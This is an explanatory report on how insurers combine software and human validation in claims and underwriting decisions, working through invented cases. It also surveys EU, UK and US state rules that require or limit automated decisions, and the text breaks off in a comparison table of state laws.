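# Human Validation and Automated Processing in Insurance Decisions

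## How an insurer makes decisions, and where software and people enter

In an insurance contract, a customer pays a premium now and the insurer promises to pay if a certain kind of loss happens later. Insurers make many small decisions about whom to cover, what to charge, which claims to pay and how much to pay on them. Employees used to make nearly all of these decisions. Software now reads much of the paperwork, sorts the cases and settles some simple ones, while people confirm other decisions, especially those that go against the customer. In a hybrid decision model like this, software completes some cases or steps alone, and a person must confirm the rest.

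Governments regulate these decisions more closely than most commercial decisions, largely because the customer pays first and the insurer later decides what it owes, keeping whatever it declines to pay. The customer often cannot check that decision, since policy wordings are long, repair estimates take expertise, and few people outside the company can see how it arrived at a price. A family with a flooded kitchen also cannot take the loss to a competitor, because an ordinary household policy does not cover damage that has already happened. Competition therefore constrains insurers less when they handle claims than when they sell policies.

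### A burst pipe, from the first call to the complaint

In an invented example, a pipe bursts under a family's kitchen sink, and the family claims €5,200: €200 to repair the pipe, €2,600 for flooring and €2,400 for cabinets.

The claim starts with a phone call or an online form, which the trade calls the first notification of loss. Traditionally, a call-centre employee then decided what kind of claim it was, how urgent it was and who should handle it. This decision immediately affects how long the customer waits for a plumber. In the next step, document intake, a clerk traditionally opened the photographs, the plumber's report and the invoices, typed the dates and amounts into the file and decided what was still missing. The family mostly notices this step when it goes wrong, for instance when the insurer asks twice for the same invoice.

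The coverage check establishes whether the policy was in force on the day of the damage, whether it covers the cause and whether an exclusion applies. A claims handler used to do this with the policy wording at hand. Suppose the policy covers a sudden escape of water, but not the repair of the pipe or damp that has built up over months. The insurer won't pay the €200 for the pipe, and the family will learn this from the final letter. The fraud check takes place around the same time. A handler used to look for warning signs, such as a policy bought the week before or an invoice already used in another claim, and pass doubtful files to a specialist investigator. An honest family normally never hears of this check, but if the handler refers the file, the family faces weeks of delay and a lot of questions.

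In valuation, the insurer calculates the cost of the damage. For larger losses, it sends a loss adjuster, an expert who inspects the damage in person. Here the adjuster concludes that one cabinet, priced at €400, was rotting well before the pipe burst. That leaves €5,200 − €200 − €400 = €4,600. The customer bears the first €300 of any loss (called the excess in Britain and the deductible in America), so the insurer owes €4,300.

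A claims handler, or a manager with a higher spending limit, then approves the €4,300 and sends a letter. This report calls this a regulated decision, meaning a decision on a customer's cover, price or claim to which law or a supervisor attaches conditions. No statute defines the term. It is also partly an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the customer. Adverse decisions include reduced and denied claims, refusal of cover, cancellation and referral for suspected fraud. The family gets most of its money and may not think it was refused anything, but €400 of the outcome depends on one person's assessment of a swollen board.

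An accounts clerk used to check the bank details and release the payment, a step that affects when the family receives the money. If the family disputes the decision about the cabinet, a complaints handler, ideally someone who had no part in that decision, decides whether it stands. After that, the family may be able to go to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

The family is directly involved in only the first call, the adjuster's visit, the letter and the complaint. These belong to the front office, which also includes sales, advice and quotations. The back office handles the internal work: document intake, data entry, checks, sorting, payment and record-keeping. Whether customers see the work is a poor guide to how much it affects the outcome, since a handler struck out the €200 in the back office.

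### A life insurance application

Life insurers assess applications through underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. Suppose a 45-year-old asks for €250,000 of cover and reports treated high blood pressure on the health questionnaire. Traditionally, a back-office clerk checked whether the form was complete. An underwriter decided whether to ask for a doctor's report, compared the answers with a ratings manual, sometimes consulted a medical officer, and then chose whether to offer the standard price, charge a higher premium, postpone the decision or refuse cover. The applicant sees little of this before hearing the result from an adviser or by letter. A refusal is an adverse decision, and the price is a regulated decision even if the applicant accepts it.

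Errors in the kitchen claim appear within weeks, but an underwriting error can stay hidden for decades. If the clerk records an answer wrongly, the mistake may only surface when the family claims on the policy, after the one person who could have explained the answer has died.

### Four kinds of software

Software can enter at any of these steps, and what a person then needs to check depends on the kind of software.

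Fixed rules are the oldest kind of automated processing. A person writes instructions in advance, such as "continue if the policy was in force on the date of the loss" or "subtract €300 from the covered amount." The same inputs always produce the same result, and a reviewer can read the rule to see why, but fixed rules cannot interpret images such as a photograph of a cabinet.

A predictive model uses patterns in past cases to compute a number, such as a 7% chance that a claim is fraudulent or a likely final cost of €4,500. Property and motor insurers report uses in claims that include analysing accident images and estimating final settlement costs, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators. Someone still has to choose the fraud score above which a file goes to an investigator, and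 that threshold is again a fixed rule.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. They are a type of generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or sound. In the kitchen claim, a language model could extract the date and amounts from the plumber's report, summarise the first call and draft the letter. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed insurers about generative AI. The uses EIOPA (2026) describes are broadly similar: extracting data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports, or writing emails and contracts.

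The typical fault of a language model is the hallucination, a fluent but false statement. In the speech *Supervising innovation in insurance* (2026), EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, imagines a customer who asks a chatbot whether the policy covers a certain kind of damage and instantly gets a reassuring but wrong yes. One remedy is to give the model the insurer's own documents along with each question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% of the insurers in EIOPA's survey do this, 21% retrain a model on their own data, and another 27% do neither and use the model unmodified.

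An agent is a language model that takes actions through other software. It could look up the policy, write to the family for a missing photograph, update the file and, with the right permissions, order the payment of €4,300. Hielkema describes agentic AI as capable of independent decisions and contrasts it with "assisted" systems, which work under human oversight. In practice, much of an agent's independence comes from the permissions the insurer gives it. The insurer can also have the agent prepare the payment and wait for a person to release it.

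One claim can pass through several of these steps, and an error in one can cause a wrong decision in a later one. Suppose a policy began on 5 May and a pipe burst on 8 May, but a language model reads the plumber's handwritten 8 as a 3. The fixed rule for dates will then refuse a valid claim. Because the rule worked as intended, a reviewer who checks only the rule will not find the error.

### Validating a case, a batch or a rule

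In the strict sense, human validation means that a person with authority to change a decision examines the case and confirms or alters the decision before it takes effect. For example, a handler validates a single case by looking at the photograph of the cabinet in the kitchen file and agreeing to the deduction before the letter goes out.

People can also validate in bulk. A team leader might receive the day's 200 proposed payments as a list, open ten of them and release them all. Or a claims manager might approve a rule once, for example that burst-pipe claims under €1,000 need no review, and software then handles every such claim from intake to payment with no human step. The industry calls this straight-through processing. A person has approved the rule, but nobody has looked at the individual claims. Approving a rule is therefore human oversight, the broader term for all supervision of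 an automated system by people, but not validation of the individual case.

Reviewing a rule can be better than reviewing single claims. Suppose a rule covers 20,000 claims a year and gets one in a hundred wrong. That produces 200 wrong outcomes in files no reviewer opened, but once somebody finds the flaw, one correction fixes it for every later claim. Handlers who work case by case might correct the same error 200 times without anyone noticing that it is the same error.

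In *The impact of generative AI on insurance analytics*, Cavadini and Bassi predict that item-by-item review will give way to thresholds and escalation rules, which determine when software acts alone and when a person steps in. In their example, software monitors the whole portfolio and alerts a committee when claims in a small segment suddenly become 10% more frequent. Both work for WTW, a firm that sells analytics software to insurers, and their forecast is not backed by a trial. Such an alert may well detect a change that affects many policies at once, but it would not detect one wrongly excluded cabinet.

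### How much of this insurers already use

Adoption figures depend a good deal on what a survey counts as use. EIOPA's survey of generative AI is the broadest recent one for Europe, with answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries. These insurers write an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to the consultancy iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). EIOPA published the results in February 2026, but answers were due by 15 July 2025 (EIOPA, 2025), so the figures describe the middle of that year.

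Of these insurers, 65% said they were using generative AI, and DLA Piper adds that a further 23% planned to within three years. EIOPA notes that most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether a system works before relying on it. The share using generative AI to handle real claims must therefore be a good deal smaller than 65%.

Insurers also started with back-office tools, which customers do not see and which made up 64% of the reported use cases. Sources differ on what the other 36% measures. Hielkema speaks of more than a third of firms developing customer-facing applications, whereas DLA Piper reads the figure as a share of use cases, which seems likelier because the two percentages add up to 100. According to a newsletter by Lehtmets, three quarters of the customer-facing applications had not got past proof of concept. If both shares apply to the 957 use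 cases that DLA Piper counts, about 86 of them, or 9%, were customer-facing and past proof of concept.

Agents were even rarer in EIOPA's sample, with 84 use cases, 49 customer-facing and 35 in the back office. Most were at an early stage. Those already in production handled modest tasks, such as informing customers about their claims or summarising calls.

In a later British survey, published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, 80% of respondents had deployed agents. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments, even when planned deployments were included. In the kitchen claim, this would mean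 that the agent prepares the €4,300 payment and a person releases it. The survey covers banks and other financial firms as well as insurers, and its detailed findings describe only the 105 firms they come from, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Ireland's central bank asked insurers specifically and found that about 85% used AI of some kind and that most of this use was not autonomous, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter Of 2026* (2026).

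American surveys of AI use include older predictive models and combine current use with plans. Among insurers that answered NAIC (2025), 92% of health insurers were using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it, compared with 88% of motor, 70% of home and 58% of life insurers. The health figure is not comparable with those for motor and home, because for health the regulators also counted generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique that insurers have long used in pricing.

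Regulators asked life insurers how much of the decision each model made. NAIC found that 48% of the models in pricing and underwriting automated the decision, compared with 18% in marketing, where most of the rest helped a person decide. The 48% is a share of models, so it does not show how many applicants got their answer from software alone. But the uses that insurers named include automated approvals and denials. EIOPA's description of cautious, assisted use is about generative AI and should not be extended to the predictive models that already decide on some life applications.

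## When European and British rules require a person

European law contains no general rule that a person must make insurance decisions. Three bodies of law determine whether an insurer may let a model reject a life insurance applicant without anyone reviewing the file. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone. The AI Act imposes oversight duties on listed sensitive uses of AI, including some in insurance. Insurance law requires insurers to keep control of their operations, whether or not they use software. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

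### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so an insurer can breach it even if no customer objects.

The prohibition applies only when three conditions are all met. There must be a decision, a term the GDPR doesn't define and the CJEU reads broadly. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. It must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly", as the automatic refusal of an online credit application does in the GDPR's example. The regulation protects only natural persons, so a company can't rely on it when an insurer refuses its warehouse claim.

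The word "solely" is hard to apply to a hybrid decision model. A decision falls outside Article 22 if a handler reads the claim and makes up her own mind, no matter how much of the file software prepared, and inside it if no employee sees the claim. The unclear case is a handler who clicks "approve" on whatever the software recommends. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention", which leaves open whether a click is an intervention.

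Article 22 permits a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the insurer relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects the same three rights in any national law that authorises automated decisions.

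These rights take effect only after the software has decided, and only if the customer uses them. An insurer can therefore comply either by having a person validate each case before the decision takes effect, which keeps the case out of Article 22, or by letting software decide under one of the exceptions and having people ready for customers who object. The second way is cheaper, but it does little for customers who don't know they can challenge a refusal.

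An insurer may base a solely automated decision on health data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have suitable safeguards in either case. The contract exception is therefore not enough for the 45-year-old with treated high blood pressure. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the applicant's only alternative is to go without life cover. An insurer would have a stronger case that consent was freely given if it offered a slower application with a human underwriter to anyone who preferred it.

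### Refusing a claim and paying one

Suppose a model classifies the damp in the photographs as having built up over months, and software therefore refuses the whole €5,200 kitchen claim without any employee looking at the file. Article 22 prohibits this refusal unless an exception applies, because software alone made the decision and the family loses money it may be owed under the contract.

The insurer would probably rely on the contract exception, since it can't perform the policy without deciding claims. But automating the decision has to be necessary, and an insurer whose handlers decided the same kind of claim last year will struggle to show that. The insurer has a better argument after a storm, when 30,000 claims may arrive in a week and automation may be the only way to pay people promptly. That argument supports automatic payments much more than automatic refusals, which can usually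 wait a few days for a handler.

It is less clear whether Article 22 also covers an automatic payment in full. The article refers to legal effects without requiring them to be bad for the customer, and paying a claim settles a debt. But the CJEU describes the article's purpose as protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing, and a family that receives everything it asked for seems to run little risk. It could still be paid too little if it did not know that the policy also covers a week in a hotel and so did not ask for it.

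Most real outcomes combine a payment with a refusal. In the family's case, the insurer approved €4,300 and refused €600 for the pipe and the rotten cabinet. The insurer can treat these as two decisions. Software could pay the €4,300 the same day, while a handler examines the €600 before anyone sends a refusal. The family gets most of its money quickly, and the handler can focus on the part that someone might dispute.

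### SCHUFA, and what it means for a vendor's fraud score

The CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

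The CJEU rejected that division of labour. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with an insufficient score. The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise consumers could not get the information the GDPR entitles them to, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

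Insurers that buy fraud detection from outside firms, as many do, are in a similar position to the bank. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the British law firm Bristows, notes that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score or probability value. The judgment doesn't mention insurance, so applying it to a fraud score takes some inference, and much depends on how the insurer uses the score.

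If a vendor scores 1,000 claims and flags 30, and the insurer refuses 28 of the 30, the score plays much the same role as SCHUFA's did, and producing it is probably a decision in its own right. If investigators instead examine the 30 claims and clear 21, the score no longer determines who gets paid, but it still determines which families face weeks of delay and questions. That delay may or may not be significant enough for Article 22. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the effect may be significant when software freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud. A family without a working kitchen could make a similar argument about a delayed claim.

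Adding a handler between the score and the refusal may not solve the problem. The CJEU looked at how heavily banks relied on the score, and did not examine whether a bank employee had also read the application. To show that its handlers really decide, an insurer would need evidence such as the override rate, the share of reviewed machine recommendations that reviewers change. If handlers reverse 21 of 30 flags, they clearly influence the decisions. If they reverse two, the score might be very good or the handlers might be following it blindly, and the rate alone can't show which.

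The vendor may also need its own exception. If it decides which data to use and for what purpose, as SCHUFA did, it is a "controller" under the GDPR and is directly responsible for meeting its duties. If it only runs the insurer's model on the insurer's instructions, responsibility stays mainly with the insurer. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something EU or national law may authorise, but that authorisation must come from a law with safeguards, not from a clause in the contract between vendor and insurer.

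The judgment's effect on fraud scores that an insurer computes in-house is less clear. Part of the CJEU's reasoning rested on a gap in legal protection that arises when three parties are involved, and that gap doesn't exist when the customer can put every question to one company. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, so an insurer would be taking a risk if it assumed the judgment was irrelevant to in-house models.

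### Germany's exception for insurers

Germany has used its power to authorise automated decisions by creating two exceptions for insurance. Under section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the right in Article 22 doesn't apply when the insurer grants a request for benefits under an insurance contract. The second exception covers decisions that apply binding fee rules for medical treatment. For example, a private health insurer can let software compare a doctor's invoice with the official fee schedule and cut an excessive item. If the customer doesn't get the full amount, the insurer has to offer the usual safeguards, including access to a person.

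The first exception also helps people who are not the insurer's customers. A cyclist hit by an insured driver has no contract with the driver's insurer, so the GDPR's contract exception is hard to apply. Section 37 refers to benefits under an insurance contract without requiring the claimant to be a party to it, so the insurer can pay the cyclist automatically.

The exception in section 37 depends on whether the insurer has granted the request. If the family asks for €4,900, the full cost of the damage less the excess, and software pays that amount, section 37 removes the right in Article 22. If software pays €4,300, the insurer has granted only part of the request and must either rely on one of the GDPR's other exceptions for the reduction or have a person validate it. German law thus separates adverse decisions from others in roughly the same way as this report.

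GDV, the German insurers' association, has tried to keep the exception and widen it. In a paper on a reform of the Act, it opposed deleting the provision on granted requests and called for changes to the other exceptions for automated insurance decisions. The provision survived until at least July 2026, when it appeared in the English version of *§ 37 BDSG*, a copy of the section on the website of DATUREX, a Dresden data protection firm.

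The German exception is also weak evidence about the scope of Article 22 itself, because lawmakers would not have needed to exempt fully granted requests if the article had never covered them. The exception doesn't bind the CJEU, but it suggests that insurers elsewhere in the EU should not assume that automatic payments are outside the GDPR's restrictions.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change would have rewritten Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. That would have greatly weakened the objection above that automatic refusals are unnecessary because handlers managed without them last year.

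The change has not become law. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the European digital rights group EDRi, the change had been dropped from a draft of the first compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. EDRi, which had campaigned against the change, welcomed its removal but was describing an early draft. A later version, the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), went to a meeting on 27 May 2026. As of August 2026, the European Parliament had not adopted its position, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Once it does, Parliament and Council must negotiate a final text, and Article 22 applies as it stands until they finish.

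### The AI Act's rules for life and health insurance

Duties under the AI Act depend on the AI system, while those under the GDPR depend on what happens to an individual. The AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, though Article 6(3) exempts some narrow or preparatory uses. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are included because they can affect people's livelihoods, including through financial exclusion and discrimination.

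The list does not include claims handling or the pricing of motor or home insurance. A model that recommends refusing an €80,000 claim after a house fire is therefore not high-risk, although one that sets the premium for a small life policy is. Even in private health insurance, the entry covers pricing but not decisions about whether to pay for an operation. The listing reflects concerns about access to cover and is a poor guide to how much a customer can lose from a single wrong decision.

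For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Article 26(2) requires the deployer of such a system, here the insurer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An insurer that builds its own underwriting model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

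If the model recommends refusing the applicant with high blood pressure because it has treated his condition as uncontrolled, Article 14 requires that the underwriter have enough information to notice this and be able to set the recommendation aside. Article 26(2) requires the insurer to assign this review to somebody who knows what a blood pressure reading means and has the authority to overrule the model. A junior clerk with a list of 200 recommendations and no power to change them would not meet this requirement.

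However, neither article requires a person to confirm every application. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for insurance. An insurer could in principle satisfy the AI Act with competent people who monitor the system and can intervene, and still need human validation of individual refusals because of Article 22 of the GDPR.

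These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and many web pages still give that date, but the EU has postponed them. For stand-alone systems under Annex III, which include life and health pricing, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved faster than the part on the GDPR and became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

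### Everything else: the EIOPA Opinion

That leaves most of insurers' uses of AI, including motor pricing, claims triage and fraud detection, outside the high-risk category. EIOPA addressed these systems in its August 2025 *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*. A newsletter item on the draft, *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, describes it as covering AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk.

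EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors to explain how they should interpret existing insurance law when an insurer uses AI. It creates no new duties for insurers. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) places it within a framework made up of the GDPR and three other laws. Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' financial soundness, also requires an effective system of governance. The Insurance Distribution Directive requires those who sell insurance to treat customers honestly and fairly, and its definition of distribution includes helping with a claim. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers failures of computer systems and outside suppliers.

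An insurer therefore can't breach the Opinion itself. But if it lets a model refuse home claims and can't tell its supervisor who checks the refusals or how often they are wrong, the supervisor could treat that as a governance failure under Solvency II. The Opinion makes this more likely because it shows supervisors how the older rules apply to the newer technology.

EIOPA (2025) describes the approach as risk-based and proportionate, meaning that an insurer should take more care where more can go wrong. A weekly check of a sample might be enough for software that sorts incoming email, since a misfiled message causes a delay that somebody will probably notice. If the software recommends refusing claims, the insurer would need trained handlers with the power to disagree, and someone to monitor whether certain groups of customers are refused more often. This approach allows straight-through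 processing where mistakes are small and easy to correct, and means that no fixed number of checks is enough for every insurer.

It is hard to say exactly what oversight should be proportionate to. EIOPA gives criteria for judging a system's impact, but any such criteria involve choices about how to weigh different harms. For example, a motor claims model might underpay 40,000 drivers by €20 each, while a home claims model wrongly refuses five families €100,000 each after a fire. The first error costs customers €800,000 in total and the second €500,000. The motor model deserves more oversight if harm is measured by total cost, but the home model deserves far more if it is measured by the loss to the worst-affected household. Two national supervisors could therefore apply the same principle in good faith and reach different conclusions.

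The postponement of the AI Act has also left a gap in guidance on life and health pricing. The Opinion doesn't cover this pricing because it is high-risk, and the AI Act's oversight duties for it won't apply until December 2027. Solvency II and the GDPR still apply in the meantime, but a life insurer has less specific guidance than a motor insurer on how its supervisor expects people to oversee an underwriting model, even though EU lawmakers consider the life insurer's model more dangerous.

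### Britain since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* moved British law away from the EU approach by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox writes that the ICO has described the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, and that the new rules don't apply to earlier decisions.

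Under the new rules, an insurer may generally let software make significant decisions alone, but it must tell customers about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. So a British insurer whose software refuses the kitchen claim doesn't have to show that automation was necessary, provided the decision uses no health or other sensitive data. The Act also rules out solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of pre-approved purposes for using personal data.

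An automatic payment probably counts as a significant decision too. The rules on commercial decisions refer to a "legal effect", while the parallel rules for the police, in the same section of the Act, refer to an "adverse legal effect". This difference suggests that Parliament chose not to exclude favourable decisions from the commercial rules. The extra burden is small for fully paid claims, since few people will contest them.

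Life and health insurers face tighter rules because they rely on health data. They may automate a significant decision with the applicant's explicit consent, or where it is necessary for a contract and a substantial public interest condition applies. Parliament had already written such a condition for insurers in paragraph 20 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018). It covers health data that an insurer needs to underwrite a policy or administer a claim, as long as the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. This gives British life insurers a way to automate underwriting without relying on consent.

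How widely insurers can use that route depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), published in draft in March 2026, expects the automated decision to be a targeted and proportionate way of meeting the insurer's obligations, with no reasonable and less intrusive alternative, but doesn't require it to be absolutely essential to the contract. An insurer will argue that applicants expect an answer in minutes and that a human underwriter takes days. A critic will reply that insurers sold life cover for generations at the slower pace, and that speed alone doesn't make automation necessary. The draft doesn't resolve this for insurance.

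The tighter rules apply even to small amounts of health data, so an insurer may come under them unexpectedly. In one of the ICO's examples, a financial firm compares data from bank accounts, social media and other sources to detect fraud. At that scale, the firm processes some health data without intending to, and it then needs a legal condition for using it. The same could happen with the kitchen claim if the family mentions in its first call that the damp has worsened a child's asthma and the fraud model analyses the transcript.

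#### When a person's involvement counts

British law now defines a solely automated decision, a term the EU text leaves open, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The minister responsible can also specify by regulation when involvement counts as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act.

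The ICO expands on the definition in its draft. The person should review the decision while the review can still change the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. This has to happen for every decision, so spot checks don't suffice, because unchecked cases get no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement.

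On this reading, the team leader who opened ten of 200 proposed payments and released them all was meaningfully involved in ten decisions at most. The other 190 were solely automated, and so are all the burst-pipe claims that go through under a rule a manager once approved. Such decisions can still be lawful, but the insurer has to provide the safeguards, and an insurer that believes it has "a human in the loop" may not have done so. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found many employers describing their recruitment software as decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement. Nothing about insurance makes the same mistake less likely there.

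The draft is less clear about fixed rules. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a simple rule that a person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, doesn't make a decision of its own. The rule that a policy must have been in force on the date of the loss seems to be of this kind. But in the previous section's example, a language model misread a handwritten 8 as a 3, so software supplied the fact to which a person's rule was applied, and the customer lost a valid claim. It would be strange if the safeguards didn't cover such a case, and an insurer can avoid the question by offering them anyway. The ICO similarly recommends that a firm apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can reliably identify the people whom its decisions significantly affect.

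All of this comes from draft guidance. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and a June copy of the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the guidance as under consultation. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected later in the year.

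#### The duty to handle claims fairly

British insurers also answer to the FCA for how they treat claimants, whatever technology they use. *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, part of the FCA's handbook for insurance business, requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, help policyholders make a claim, not reject claims unreasonably, and pay promptly once a settlement is agreed. The rule doesn't mention people or software. The requirement to pay promptly favours automating simple payments, but refusing a claim automatically is risky when the file contains something unusual, because the refusal could be unreasonable.

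The FCA's Consumer Duty, a broader set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, also covers claims. An FCA review of how insurers handled business interruption claims found that quality checks focused too much on the financial outcome and missed unreasonable delays, according to the Actuarial Post's *FCA publishes review of BI insurance claims handling*. An insurer that judges its software only by whether the final amount was right would repeat the error.

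Applying a sensible rule can lead an insurer to refuse a claim unreasonably. Browne Jacobson's *Evidence of the insurance markets learnings from the consumer duty* describes a customer whose insurer refused his mobile phone claim because the phone's identification number had not been blocked. An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, recommended upholding his complaint because he had done what he could to get the phone blocked and there was no evidence that the claim was otherwise invalid. The insurer replied that the requirement was standard in the industry and that giving way would be a "slippery slope". The ombudsman service pointed to an FCA rule under which rejecting a claim for breach of a condition is unreasonable unless the circumstances of the claim are connected to the breach. Software can easily check whether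 a number has been blocked, but to handle this claim fairly, somebody also had to find out why it hadn't been and whether that had anything to do with the loss.

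## When American rules require a person

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left insurance regulation mainly to the states. Each state has its own insurance statutes and insurance department, so a model can be lawful in one state and restricted in another. Few state rules require a person to make decisions in home or motor insurance. The explicit requirements are in health insurance, where several states now allow only a doctor or another licensed clinician to make certain refusals.

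American health insurers refuse many requests through utilization review, in which the insurer checks whether a treatment is medically necessary. When the check comes before the treatment, insurers call it prior authorization. If a doctor asks an insurer to approve 20 sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation, the insurer can approve all 20, approve only 12, ask for more records or refuse. A patient whose request is refused may go without the treatment, and a payment months later can't fully undo that.

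### Four state laws on refusing treatment

Before the present concern about AI, California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) added that an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

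California also regulates how software may help. A tool must draw on the patient's own clinical information and can't base its determination solely on data about a group. For example, it can't determine how many sessions a knee patient needs solely from the fact that most knee patients stop after 12. An insurer's written refusal to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision.

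Arizona's law, by contrast, does not mention AI. As introduced, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned the use of AI to deny a claim on medical grounds. The enacted text instead requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually before the insurer issues it, a rule in force since 1 July 2026. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This wording also covers recommendations from nurses and outside contractors, and it applies whether or not a particular program counts as AI.

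Arizona already required a medical director with an unrestricted state licence to make and sign direct denials of prior authorization, according to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025). ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that a separate law removed the signature requirement in September 2025, although insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible. House Bill 2175 adds a standard for how the director reaches the decision, for both claims for treatment and requests for prior authorization.

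Texas Senate Bill 815 bars utilization review agents, the organisations that check whether care is medically necessary, from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". An adverse determination is a finding that care is experimental, or is not medically necessary or appropriate. The ban covers health plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026.

As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would only have stopped an algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a refusal. A later, much broader version would have stopped agents from using software "in any way to suggest" a refusal or help make one. The final wording falls between the two, and lawyers can still disagree about whether it covers software that recommends a refusal which a doctor then adopts.

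Maryland's law resembles California's. Under the bill text in the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), software may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the health care provider's role in the determination. Insurers must review each tool's performance at least every quarter. Maryland adds a requirement that insurers state, in their quarterly reports to the state's insurance commissioner, whether they used AI or other software in making adverse decisions. The same reports contain the number of adverse decisions overturned on reconsideration. The commissioner could therefore investigate whether refusals involving software are overturned more often, although a difference might only reflect the kinds of treatment involved.

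| State | Decisions covered | Who must decide | What software may still do | Can software approve in full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or competent licensed health professional | Support the review, using the patient's own clinical information | Probably |
| Arizona | Denying a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer's medical director, case by case | Recommend, if the director doesn't rely on it alone | Yes |
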